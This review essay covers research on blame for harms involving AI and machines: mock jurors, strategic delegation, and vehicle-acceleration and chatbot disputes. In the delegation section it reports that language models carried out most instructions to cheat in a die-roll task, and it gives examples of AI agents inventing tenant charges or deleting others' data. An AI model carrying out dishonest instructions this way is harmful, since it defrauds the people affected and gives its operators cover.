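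But fixed totals are only part of the explanation. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales throughout, and when they added a developer who had skipped or ignored security tests, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. In another version, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. These comparisons are again between separately recruited groups. If the effect is real, an operator could be blamed less just by describing one machine as several.

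### Blame that the AI cannot keep

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what people do with the blame they have given to an AI once they learn that it cannot legally be at fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each person two of four fictional lawsuits, all over a $100,000 loss. In one, an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to a chatbot for feedback. The chatbot's company trains its AI on the novel, strangers extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal. In another, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes the business records of a neighbour who shares the server. The other two involve a faked kidnapping call and a diet plan. In each story, the same company makes and deploys the AI.

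The mock jurors first learned that an act counts as legally relevant fault if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and it made that kind of harm foreseeable. In the first phase, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Counting each case separately, jurors blamed the AI in 97 of 389 judgments (25%). They did so far more often in the novel and server cases (40% and 37%) than in the kidnapping and diet cases (16% and 10%), where there was no evidence that the AI's output had done any damage.

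In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors had given identical answers in the case of the novel, but they now went separate ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
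| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave all of the AI's 15% to the company. Juror B spread it among everyone, and Juror C reduced the company's share while raising the other two. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where fault first given to the AI ends up with the victim or the user. They measure it in two ways, each based on a different assumption about the normal result.

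The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Leakage is the rise in the victim's share plus the rise in the user's. It is zero for A, 2 + 6 = 8 points for B, and 15 + 10 = 25 points for C. C's leakage exceeds the AI's original 15% because the company's own share also fell by 10 points.

When one party is removed from the list, the others' shares must grow somewhat, and the proportional measure allows for this. If the AI had a% of the fault, a party that had s% is now expected to have 100 × s/(100 − a)%. When a is 15, the expected shares are 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the user. Juror B's answer matches these after rounding, so there is no leakage. Juror C's shares for the victim and user are 13.2 and 3.8 points higher than expected, a leakage of 17 points.

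The division of blame affects how much money the author can recover. If the court deducts his share of the fault from the $100,000, he can recover $90,000 under A's division, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's. If his friend is also broke and the company owes only its own share, he gets $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000, respectively.

On the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. On the proportional measure, fault leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two judgments that had put all the fault on the AI. Across all 389 judgments, including those that never blamed the AI, the figures are 18% and 7%. The proportional figures are better evidence that jurors changed their view of the other parties, since the absolute measure also counts people who merely scaled up their earlier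 answers.

Not every juror excused the company. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may simply be second thoughts. Every juror started with the AI as an option, so researchers would also need jurors who never had that option to learn whether a company gains by getting people to blame its AI.

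Joo's results suggest that people who see minds in AI should be more likely to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues found at most weak evidence of this. The fault people assigned to the AI had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.11 with two measures of perceived mind, and neither could be distinguished from zero. But they asked about the AI systems that jurors use in daily life, while Joo asked about the one in the story.

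### When jurors learn who will pay

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught the jurors how their percentages would translate into money, and a live calculator showed the result as they typed. A third of the jurors learned only rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The others learned a rule with a sharp jump. Under one such rule, a victim who bears at least half of the fault gets nothing, so a juror who sympathised with the victim could lower his share of the fault from 50% to 49% and get him $51,000.

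Jurors rarely moved across the threshold of a rule with a jump. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) when they had been taught about the jump, and in 3 of 131 (2.3%) when they had not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Across all four, learning about the jump made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6).

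The jurors who crossed a threshold seldom explained themselves convincingly. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to exactly 49% and repeated an earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award, after assuming that the company had assured the user the manuscript would be safe. The story contained no such assurance. Nobody who gave a reason mentioned the money. They may have been hiding their motive or sincerely had a new thought about the case, and their written explanations don't show which.

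The low rate of crossing the threshold is less reassuring because many jurors had no reason to cross it. For the rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault at all, only 23% of the judgments were in the range where Nguyen and colleagues thought jurors would be tempted to make a small change. The jurors also did not know whether the user could pay, so they could not tell how badly the victim needed the company's money.

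### Which account is worth giving

The combine model can include this partial success. Suppose a believed story reduces the contractor's bill by only a fraction g. Lying then costs less on average than confessing if the chance of being caught is below gS/(gS + F), where S is the $80,000 loss and F is the penalty. A smaller g lowers this threshold, so fewer lies are worth the risk. In the hacking story, a user's blame fell 43%, from 87 to 50, when the AI had chosen the method. Blame ratings don't measure damages, but if the contractor's bill fell by the same fraction, the threshold would drop from 80% to 63% with the $20,000 penalty and from 20% to 10% with the $320,000 penalty.

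For an operator, "the machine did it" is a fairly poor excuse by itself. People who accept it may still think a human should have stopped the machine, as they did in the bank and handover experiments. Saying that the machine chose the harmful method is a much better excuse, so someone who ordered that method has a reason to lie about the instruction or delete it.

Denying that one could have prevented the harm may be an even better defence. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the fault percentages at random. The letting agency's clerk would therefore do better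 to say that the screen hid the account number than that the software picked it. For a professional whose job is to exercise judgment, like the judge in Ozer and colleagues' story, having followed the algorithm is hardly an excuse.

Avery's participants faulted the driver even when the handover came only moments before the crash. A maker may therefore be able to shift blame without lying, by announcing that the human had control at the time and leaving out for how long. The operator's best reply is to explain why the short time matters. In a further experiment with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that people perform badly when a machine suddenly gives them control or when they have to check its advice. The average for the bail case then moved from 38.3 to 49.4, almost an even split between the judge and the AI. Avery stated outright in the text that handovers set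 people up for failure, so participants may just have given the answer it suggested. A driver's expert witness would presumably tell a jury the same thing.

A deployer can describe its AI as a limited tool under an employee's supervision, which probably increases the employee's share of the blame. Or it can give the AI a name and personality, so that people blame the AI more. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the AI's blame would later move to customers and victims, but in 26 of the 97 judgments the company ended up with essentially all of the AI's fault. The second approach is risky for a company that expects jurors like Juror A.

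### From vignettes to juries

Almost all of these experiments give participants the facts, such as that the user ordered the hacking or that the car handed over control. The bank experiments leave out who made the mistake, but nobody in them gives an account that might be false. The experiments therefore measure how people divide blame under a given version of events, but not how often people believe a false version, which matters just as much to someone deciding whether to lie.

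The participants also differ from real jurors. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree and substantial experience of online studies, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey gave up. The participants worked alone, without witnesses, lawyers or anyone to discuss the case with. Discussion could weaken an unusual opinion or spread it to the rest of the jury. Its effect may matter more when a machine is involved, because people seem to disagree more in those cases. In Nyilasy and colleagues' first study, the standard deviation of the answers was 33 points with an AI teammate and 24 with a human one.

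A little evidence from real trials suggests that jurors adjust fault to reach a result. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in places where that would deny the victim any compensation. This fits the small shift among the mock jurors, although places with different rules may differ in other ways too. Verdicts cannot show blame leakage directly, because the form that a real jury fills in never lists an AI.

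Jurors' habits can also affect cases that never reach a jury. Avery points out that if insurers and defence lawyers expect jurors to fault the human driver, they will make lower settlement offers. An injured driver might then accept one because both sides expect fumble bias, even if the jury in that case would have blamed the car.

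## Handing decisions to a machine to avoid blame

The contractor in the combine example shifts the blame after the accident. People can also shift blame beforehand, by letting someone or something else make a decision that might go wrong. They can then truthfully say they did not make the decision. Their account is slanted only if they leave out what they knew or hoped the delegate would do.

### Delegating to a person or a die

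In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how well people avoid blame by handing a decision to another person. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from anyone in the group.

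First players who chose the unequal split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose the same split, they lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating also earned first players the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for sharing equally and 4.73 for choosing the unequal split. When punishment was possible, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when it was not. In a version with ten rounds, punishers did not become stricter with delegators, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

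In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unequal split. When the die picked that split, he lost 2.98 points in punishment, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Using the die therefore reduced his punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a human had reduced it by more than two thirds.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain such differences with a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose an observer sees a 40% chance of the unequal split before anyone moves. If delegating raises this to 50% and the second player's choice raises it to 100%, the first player caused 10 of the 60 percentage points and bears a sixth of the responsibility. Chance bears no responsibility under this measure, so a first player who raises the risk by rolling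 a die bears all of it. The measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of unkind intentions.

Nobody can take money from an AI system or the die, but an AI system, like the second player, seems to choose, and that appearance may matter. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013), the second player had only two options, both unfair. First players still escaped some punishment by delegating, and punishers took more from the powerless second player than if the first had chosen directly. Punishers did not take more from the second player when that player could only start a random draw.

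### Punishing people who delegate to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles, and then decided whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or a delegate's. For 76 people the delegate was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random and paid the bonus only if that answer was correct.

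The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. This person set an amount for each possible case without knowing which had occurred. The averages were all positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward:

| Delegate available | Outcome | Reward for own work | Reward for delegating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
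| Human | Bad | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine | Good | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Machine | Bad | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine were 44 cents better off than those who had failed in person, while people who had delegated to a human were only 10 cents better off. The 44-cent difference is the only statistically significant one in Feier and colleagues' table (p = 0.041). They conclude that people can use machines to avoid punishment.

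The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers tested each difference separately, but reported no test of whether the machine's advantage was larger than the human's. Delegating to the machine also earned 32 cents extra when the outcome was good. If that is more than chance, most of the 44 cents may reflect approval of using the machine rather than a willingness to excuse its failures. Also, nobody could punish the delegate. In Zurich, much of the punishment moved to the second player, which might explain why delegating to a person helped so much more there.

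A larger, preregistered experiment found no advantage for machines, although it studied advice instead of delegation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points (£4) and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from another person or from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

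They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. When selfish people had been advised to make that choice, they spent 4.35 points if the adviser was human and 4.33 if it was an AI. Like the participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' vignettes, they held the decision-maker more responsible when the selfish advice came from an AI, but they did not punish the decision-maker more for it. Ratings of responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how much people will spend on punishment.

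People who delegate a decision can also lose goodwill. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a game in which borrowers were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the lending decision, especially to an algorithm. The borrowers attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. Even so, lenders were more willing to delegate to algorithms than to people.

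### Escaping one's own blame

People may also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, none of whom faced punishment. Participants decided which of two charities would receive a donation. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. They could instead give $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Their own pay did not depend on the choice, and the researchers carried out the decisions of one in ten participants.

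Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to a delegate, in which case they would never learn the result. In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated if the delegate was an AI and 6.75% if it was another participant. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. (It was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had not delegated.)

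The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was real, participants delegated more often to the AI (29.7% vs. 25.9%) and less often to a person (15.9% vs. 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech suggest that people who face a real choice want to get rid of the responsibility but find it hard to justify giving it to a random stranger, while they can tell themselves that an AI will decide better.

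The reasons people gave fit this. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Only 27 people delegated to a person, of whom one (4%) gave the first reason and 12 (44%) gave the second.

People who sincerely trusted AI would give the same answers, so Hüholt and Szech also checked whether people's opinion of AI depended on their situation. Everyone in the second experiment rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had assigned these situations at random, so earlier opinions cannot explain the pattern. People seem to have thought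 better of AI when that belief was useful to them.

The shift is small (0.18 points), and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. A real decision may also have made people think harder about the particular AI, which could raise their ratings without any self-deception. But if the effect is self-serving, the threat of exposure won't deter people who have convinced themselves to trust the AI, just as it didn't deter the sincere contractors in the combine model.

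In the Karlsruhe experiments, nobody gained money by delegating. Tontrup and Sprigman added a financial temptation in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could have ChatGPT complete the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% used ChatGPT even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others.

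People with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes it less plausible that the results arose simply because selfish people were keener to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman think that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so gain more from sharing the responsibility. They also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to separate the effect of sharing responsibility from that of merely putting something between giver and recipient.

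Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this result in a game where group members must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. A selfish player in that game also risks his own money, so he has less reason to want a selfish delegate.

### Why vague instructions help

Someone who wants a dishonest result has to convey that to the delegate somehow. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how the form of the instruction affects cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

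One group of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional, and the rates among those who delegated were very similar:

| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each number | 95% |
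| By rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 15% honesty rate is close to the 14% that random choices would produce, since the dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest. But random choices would also put only 14% of people at full profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the cheaters in this group cheated as much as possible. The difference between interfaces also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

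A vague goal can help a dishonest person avoid blame because honest people give vague goals too. Suppose the manager of the letting agency wants to keep more of the tenants' deposits. She could order the AI agent to charge every tenant for cleaning that never happened, or she could tell it to "reduce refunds" and let it discover that inventing cleaning charges does this well. An honest manager might also ask it to reduce refunds if she thought her staff were overlooking real damage.

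A hypothetical example shows how much a vague instruction protects a dishonest manager. Suppose half of all managers want invented charges. If 60% of these managers and 30% of honest ones would give the vague instruction, seeing it should raise an observer's suspicion from 50% to only 67%. If 60% of dishonest managers would give the explicit order, but only 1% of honest ones would do so by mistake, seeing that order should raise suspicion to 98%. Checking the software would not help much with the vague instruction, because the manager can admit its exact wording and dispute only what she meant.

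The vague instruction may also leave her truly ignorant of what the agent does. She would have to think of a false cleaning charge to order one, but if she asks only for lower refunds, she need never find out how the agent achieves them. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, since people can profit without having to see themselves as dishonest. Observers seem to partly accept this excuse, as they did for the user in Carro and Lagnado's hacking story who asked only for money.

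But deniability does not explain everything. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when participants wrote explicit rules, which offers very little deniability. The researchers had not expected this drop. One possible reason is that participants who reported rolls themselves had to lie separately about each one, while those who wrote rules had to lie only once.

Instructions in ordinary language led to much less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote to their delegates in their own words, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare slightly less of the income on average (82.9%) than they told humans to declare (85.0%). The design of the interface therefore seems to matter more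 than whether the delegate is a machine.

Across the two tasks, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% to 95%. A person who refuses could later testify about what the manager wanted. Köbis and colleagues note that machines may leave more evidence of a different kind. That possibility gives a careful manager who wants to cheat another reason to keep the instruction vague.

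### Motive or convenience

People also delegate because they are busy or expect the delegate to do better. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, 56% of participants who could delegate to a machine did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who expected to have made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, whether the delegate was a machine or a human. If delegating to a machine helped people escape punishment, participants did not noticeably take advantage of it.

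About half of participants delegated whichever interface they were given, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the interface was vague. In the later studies, after trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. This suggests that many people use deniability when it is available but don't seek it out. If so, interface designers have a good deal of influence over how much people cheat.

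Convenience is a poor explanation for Tontrup and Sprigman's result, because involving ChatGPT took longer. It might explain part of the Karlsruhe result, since participants with a real donation could avoid a difficult choice by delegating, whereas those with a hypothetical one never had to choose a charity. But saving effort should have made human delegates more attractive too, and participants delegated to them less.

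The best evidence that people delegate to escape punishment still comes from the Zurich experiment, where delegation to another person rose from 17% to 56% when punishment was possible. Neither of the two machine experiments included this comparison, since Feier and colleagues always allowed punishment and Hüholt and Szech never did. Managers may even prefer a person to a machine as a scapegoat. Leib and colleagues cite a study by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms.

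The stakes in the die-roll studies were also small, since a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Many people who would cheat for that amount would not falsify a tenant's bill, while others might be tempted only by larger sums. Companies may also have legal reasons to let an AI decide, which participants lacked because they could not be sued.

Most participants also made their choice once, among strangers. Even in the ten-round version in Zurich, the computer reshuffled the groups after each round, so nobody could build a reputation for using others to avoid blame. The letting agency's manager, by contrast, would see the refund figures and the complaints every month. Her first instruction to "reduce refunds" might be innocent, but if she repeats it after twenty tenants have complained about invented cleaning charges, she can hardly say she didn't know what the agent would do.

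## Operators and companies that blame the machine

The longest record of people blaming a machine concerns cars that supposedly accelerate by themselves. Typically, a driver is pulling into a parking space when the car surges forward and hits a wall. The driver reports that the brake did nothing, and the maker replies that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Investigators used to have only the wreck, the scene and testimony as evidence. They can now compare the driver's account with data from event data recorders, which store the speed and pedal positions for the last few seconds before a crash.

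### What the recorders registered

In 2010 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), inspected 58 Toyotas after reports of unintended acceleration. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that six cars had no usable data and twelve crashes did not involve unintended acceleration. In one of the other 40, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. NHTSA concluded that in the remaining 39 the driver had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake, sometimes together with the brake.

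In 2019 investor Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall Tesla's cars for a similar problem, sudden acceleration. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) covers 217 crashes, 118 of them with data. The agency found no sign of a fault in the cars and attributed the acceleration to drivers' mistakes. It gave no exact count of pedal errors, but it set aside only six crashes as unrelated to the complaint, so the count must be at least 112.

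| | Toyota | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes examined | 58 | 217 |
| Crashes with usable data | 52 | 118 |
| Pedal errors, in NHTSA's judgment | 39 | At least 112 |
| No braking | 74% of pedal errors | 90% |
| Braking only at the last moment | 15% | 10% |
| Use of the accelerator | Held or pressed further in 90% | Pressed at least 85% of the way in 97% |

The data suggest that most of these drivers were sincerely mistaken, at least at the time, though they had a good deal to gain by blaming the car, since a defect would shift the cost of the crash to its maker. A driver who knows that her foot is on the accelerator lifts it when the car surges, but most of these drivers pressed harder, as someone does who thinks she is braking. According to a case-by-case table from NHTSA (2011), drivers in at least 28 of the 39 Toyota pedal errors said they had been using the brakes. Some may have realised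 their mistake later and kept quiet, which a recorder cannot detect.

Other patterns are also consistent with driver confusion. More than half of the Toyota errors happened during parking manoeuvres, and 62% of the drivers were 65 or older. About half of the Tesla crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car.

One Tesla owner wrote that she had stopped in her driveway and was waiting for the garage door to open fully when the car leapt forward. Video from the car showed that it never stopped and that the garage doors stayed closed. The car's log recorded the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second. Another owner left his car locked on a snowy driveway, saw it move down to the street and reported that it had accelerated. Sparks cited this as a case in which nobody could reasonably accuse the driver of pressing the accelerator. That was true, but the motors were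 off, and NHTSA concluded that the car had slid.

Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reported that Sparks held a short position in Tesla's stock, so he stood to profit if the price fell. That is a reason to check his petition carefully, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved it. According to the same report, he took up the issue after hearing from someone who had experienced it.

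Some of the complaints about Toyota look more opportunistic. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal crashes, 64 of them since October 2009, when Toyota announced a large recall over trapped pedals. Police suspected alcohol or drugs in 12 of the 75 crashes, and their reports indicated a medical condition in 11. Two complaints filed after the recall alleged that a trapped pedal had caused a fatal crash, but NHTSA found no sign of a trapped pedal in the police reports, and police had cited both drivers for impaired driving. Grief could still explain some of the late complaints, since relatives filed several of them years after the crash, and some said they were looking for a reason it had happened.

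The figure of 39 out of 40 can't be generalized to all such complaints, because NHTSA picked crashes with accessible data and owners who agreed to an inspection. Pedal errors also don't rule out a problem with the car's design. NHTSA wrote in 2011 that the placement of pedals may make such mistakes more likely. In 2023 a second petitioner argued that Tesla's controls make drivers more likely to confuse the pedals, since lifting a foot off the accelerator already slows the car considerably. NHTSA denied that petition too, citing very few relevant incidents and cars that had responded as intended, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026). Whether the cars responded as intended doesn't matter if the complaint is that drivers press the wrong pedal, so the denial has to rest on the small number of incidents.

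### Bookout v. Toyota

NHTSA did not blame drivers for every incident. It thought floor mats that trapped the accelerator most likely caused the few long, high-speed runaways, which are the most dangerous kind. Toyota recalled nearly eight million cars for trapped and sticking pedals and paid $48.8 million in penalties after investigations into whether it had acted in time. Drivers who blamed the car were therefore sometimes right, though the fault was in a mat or pedal, not the electronics.

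NASA engineers had looked for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). They found nothing likely to open the throttle wide. They confirmed that two faults could in theory combine to do so under very specific conditions, but saw no evidence that this had happened on the road.

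Critics thought the investigators had stopped too early. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that campaigns on vehicle safety, pointed out that NASA had found "tin whiskers", hair-like metal growths that can cause short circuits, in virtually every pedal sensor of one type that it inspected. NHTSA's report had already discussed this fault, which could make a car jerk forward when the driver pressed the accelerator. But releasing the pedal ended the surge and the brakes still worked, so the fault would not explain a long runaway.

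In October 2013 an Oklahoma City jury blamed a Toyota's electronics for a case of sudden acceleration. Jean Bookout, then 76, was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry in September 2007 when she found that she couldn't stop. The car hit an embankment, injuring her badly and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that several problems in it could have caused the acceleration. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" of others. It was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate without the driver's command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013).

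Bookout's side also had physical evidence. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* reports that she had pulled the parking brake and that the rear tyres left skid marks 100 and 50 feet long. The marks show that she was trying to stop, which makes it very unlikely that she invented the story. They are weaker evidence of a software fault, because a driver who was pressing the wrong pedal and believed the brakes had failed might also pull the parking brake.

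The verdict does not necessarily contradict the NASA study. NASA searched for a defect that could explain complaints across many cars and did not find one. In comments published by the Center for Auto Safety (2013), Barr later said that NASA had never ruled software out and that his team had found the defects NASA missed. The jurors had to decide only whether a defect was the more likely explanation for one crash. They did not have to be unanimous, since nine votes were enough, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) reported that they were split. Toyota strongly disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could add punitive damages. It had won three earlier trials, none of which involved the software defect that Barr described.

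As in the combine model, many false complaints make the rare true one harder to believe, even if most of the drivers who make them are sincere.

### The crash in Katy

Driver assistance makes such disputes harder, because the car can drive itself and respond to the driver's foot at the same time. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving, which can steer, accelerate and brake but requires a fully attentive driver. He said he was on a delivery run, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to the arrest affidavit quoted in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

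Three days later, Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president responsible for the software, replied on X to a post complaining about the press coverage. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had kept it pressed even after the crash, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the system drives slowly through neighbourhood streets.

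On 15 July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, released a preliminary finding that supports part of each account. The driver had engaged the system, and before the crash he "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100% (NTSB, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The board has not determined the probable cause.

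"Engaged" and "overridden" can both be true, because pressing the accelerator does not necessarily switch the system off. Pearl (2026), in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash*, compares it to cruise control, which takes the driver's input and stays in the same mode. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, a post from Marquette University Law School, notes that in Tesla's older Autopilot system the accelerator overrode the speed control but left the automatic steering and emergency braking on. The post leaves open whether Full Self-Driving works the same way, but calls "overridden" probably somewhat misleading. It is therefore incomplete to say only that the car was driving itself or only that the driver overrode the system, because the accelerator was pressed and the system may still have been controlling other functions. Musk's remark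 describes how the car drives when nobody is pressing the accelerator, but someone was pressing it in this crash.

According to court records described in FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the car had signalled left and begun to turn when the accelerator went down. The steering wheel then started turning right, and the car headed for the cul-de-sac where Avila lived. The pedal reached 100% within six seconds. Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) ran under a headline that described a human steering the car. That goes further than the NTSB's preliminary finding, which concerns the accelerator and leaves open who or what turned the wheel.

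The data are strong evidence that the software did not speed up the car by itself, but much weaker evidence about whether the driver was conscious. He may have fallen asleep, which leaves no trace in a blood test, and slumped onto the pedal. He may have woken in confusion and pressed it instead of the brake, as the Toyota drivers apparently did. Or he may have sped up on purpose and then forgotten or lied about it. Investigators found that in May he had searched the internet for phrases such as "Tesla fsd too timid", which suggests he was impatient with the system but doesn't show what he did that evening. He denied feeling ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

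He has a strong reason to want people to believe him, because prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, which carries two to twenty years in prison in Texas, as Electrek reported. On the other hand, he agreed to let the police download the car's data. A lying driver who knew what the car had stored would have had good reason to refuse, though the police might well have got the data anyway. In the terms of the combine model, a check was almost certain to happen and easy to make, so a deliberate lie about the pedal would have been a very bad risk. But people in hospital after a crash don't usually work out the odds, and he may not have known what the car records.

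Tesla had a reason to blame the driver, since regulators were already considering whether its system needed a recall, but its statement about the pedal has held up so far. Avila's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, and its lawyers want to analyse the crash data themselves. Proof that the driver fully pressed the accelerator may not clear Tesla. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury found against the company even though that driver also had his foot on the accelerator.

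### A chatbot and a legal brief

Companies and professionals can blame software for what it says as well as for crashes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about claiming a reduced fare after a death in the family. Air Canada refused the refund. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the correct page, according to Business Law Today. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, and held that customers need not check one part of a website against another, as Mondaq reported.

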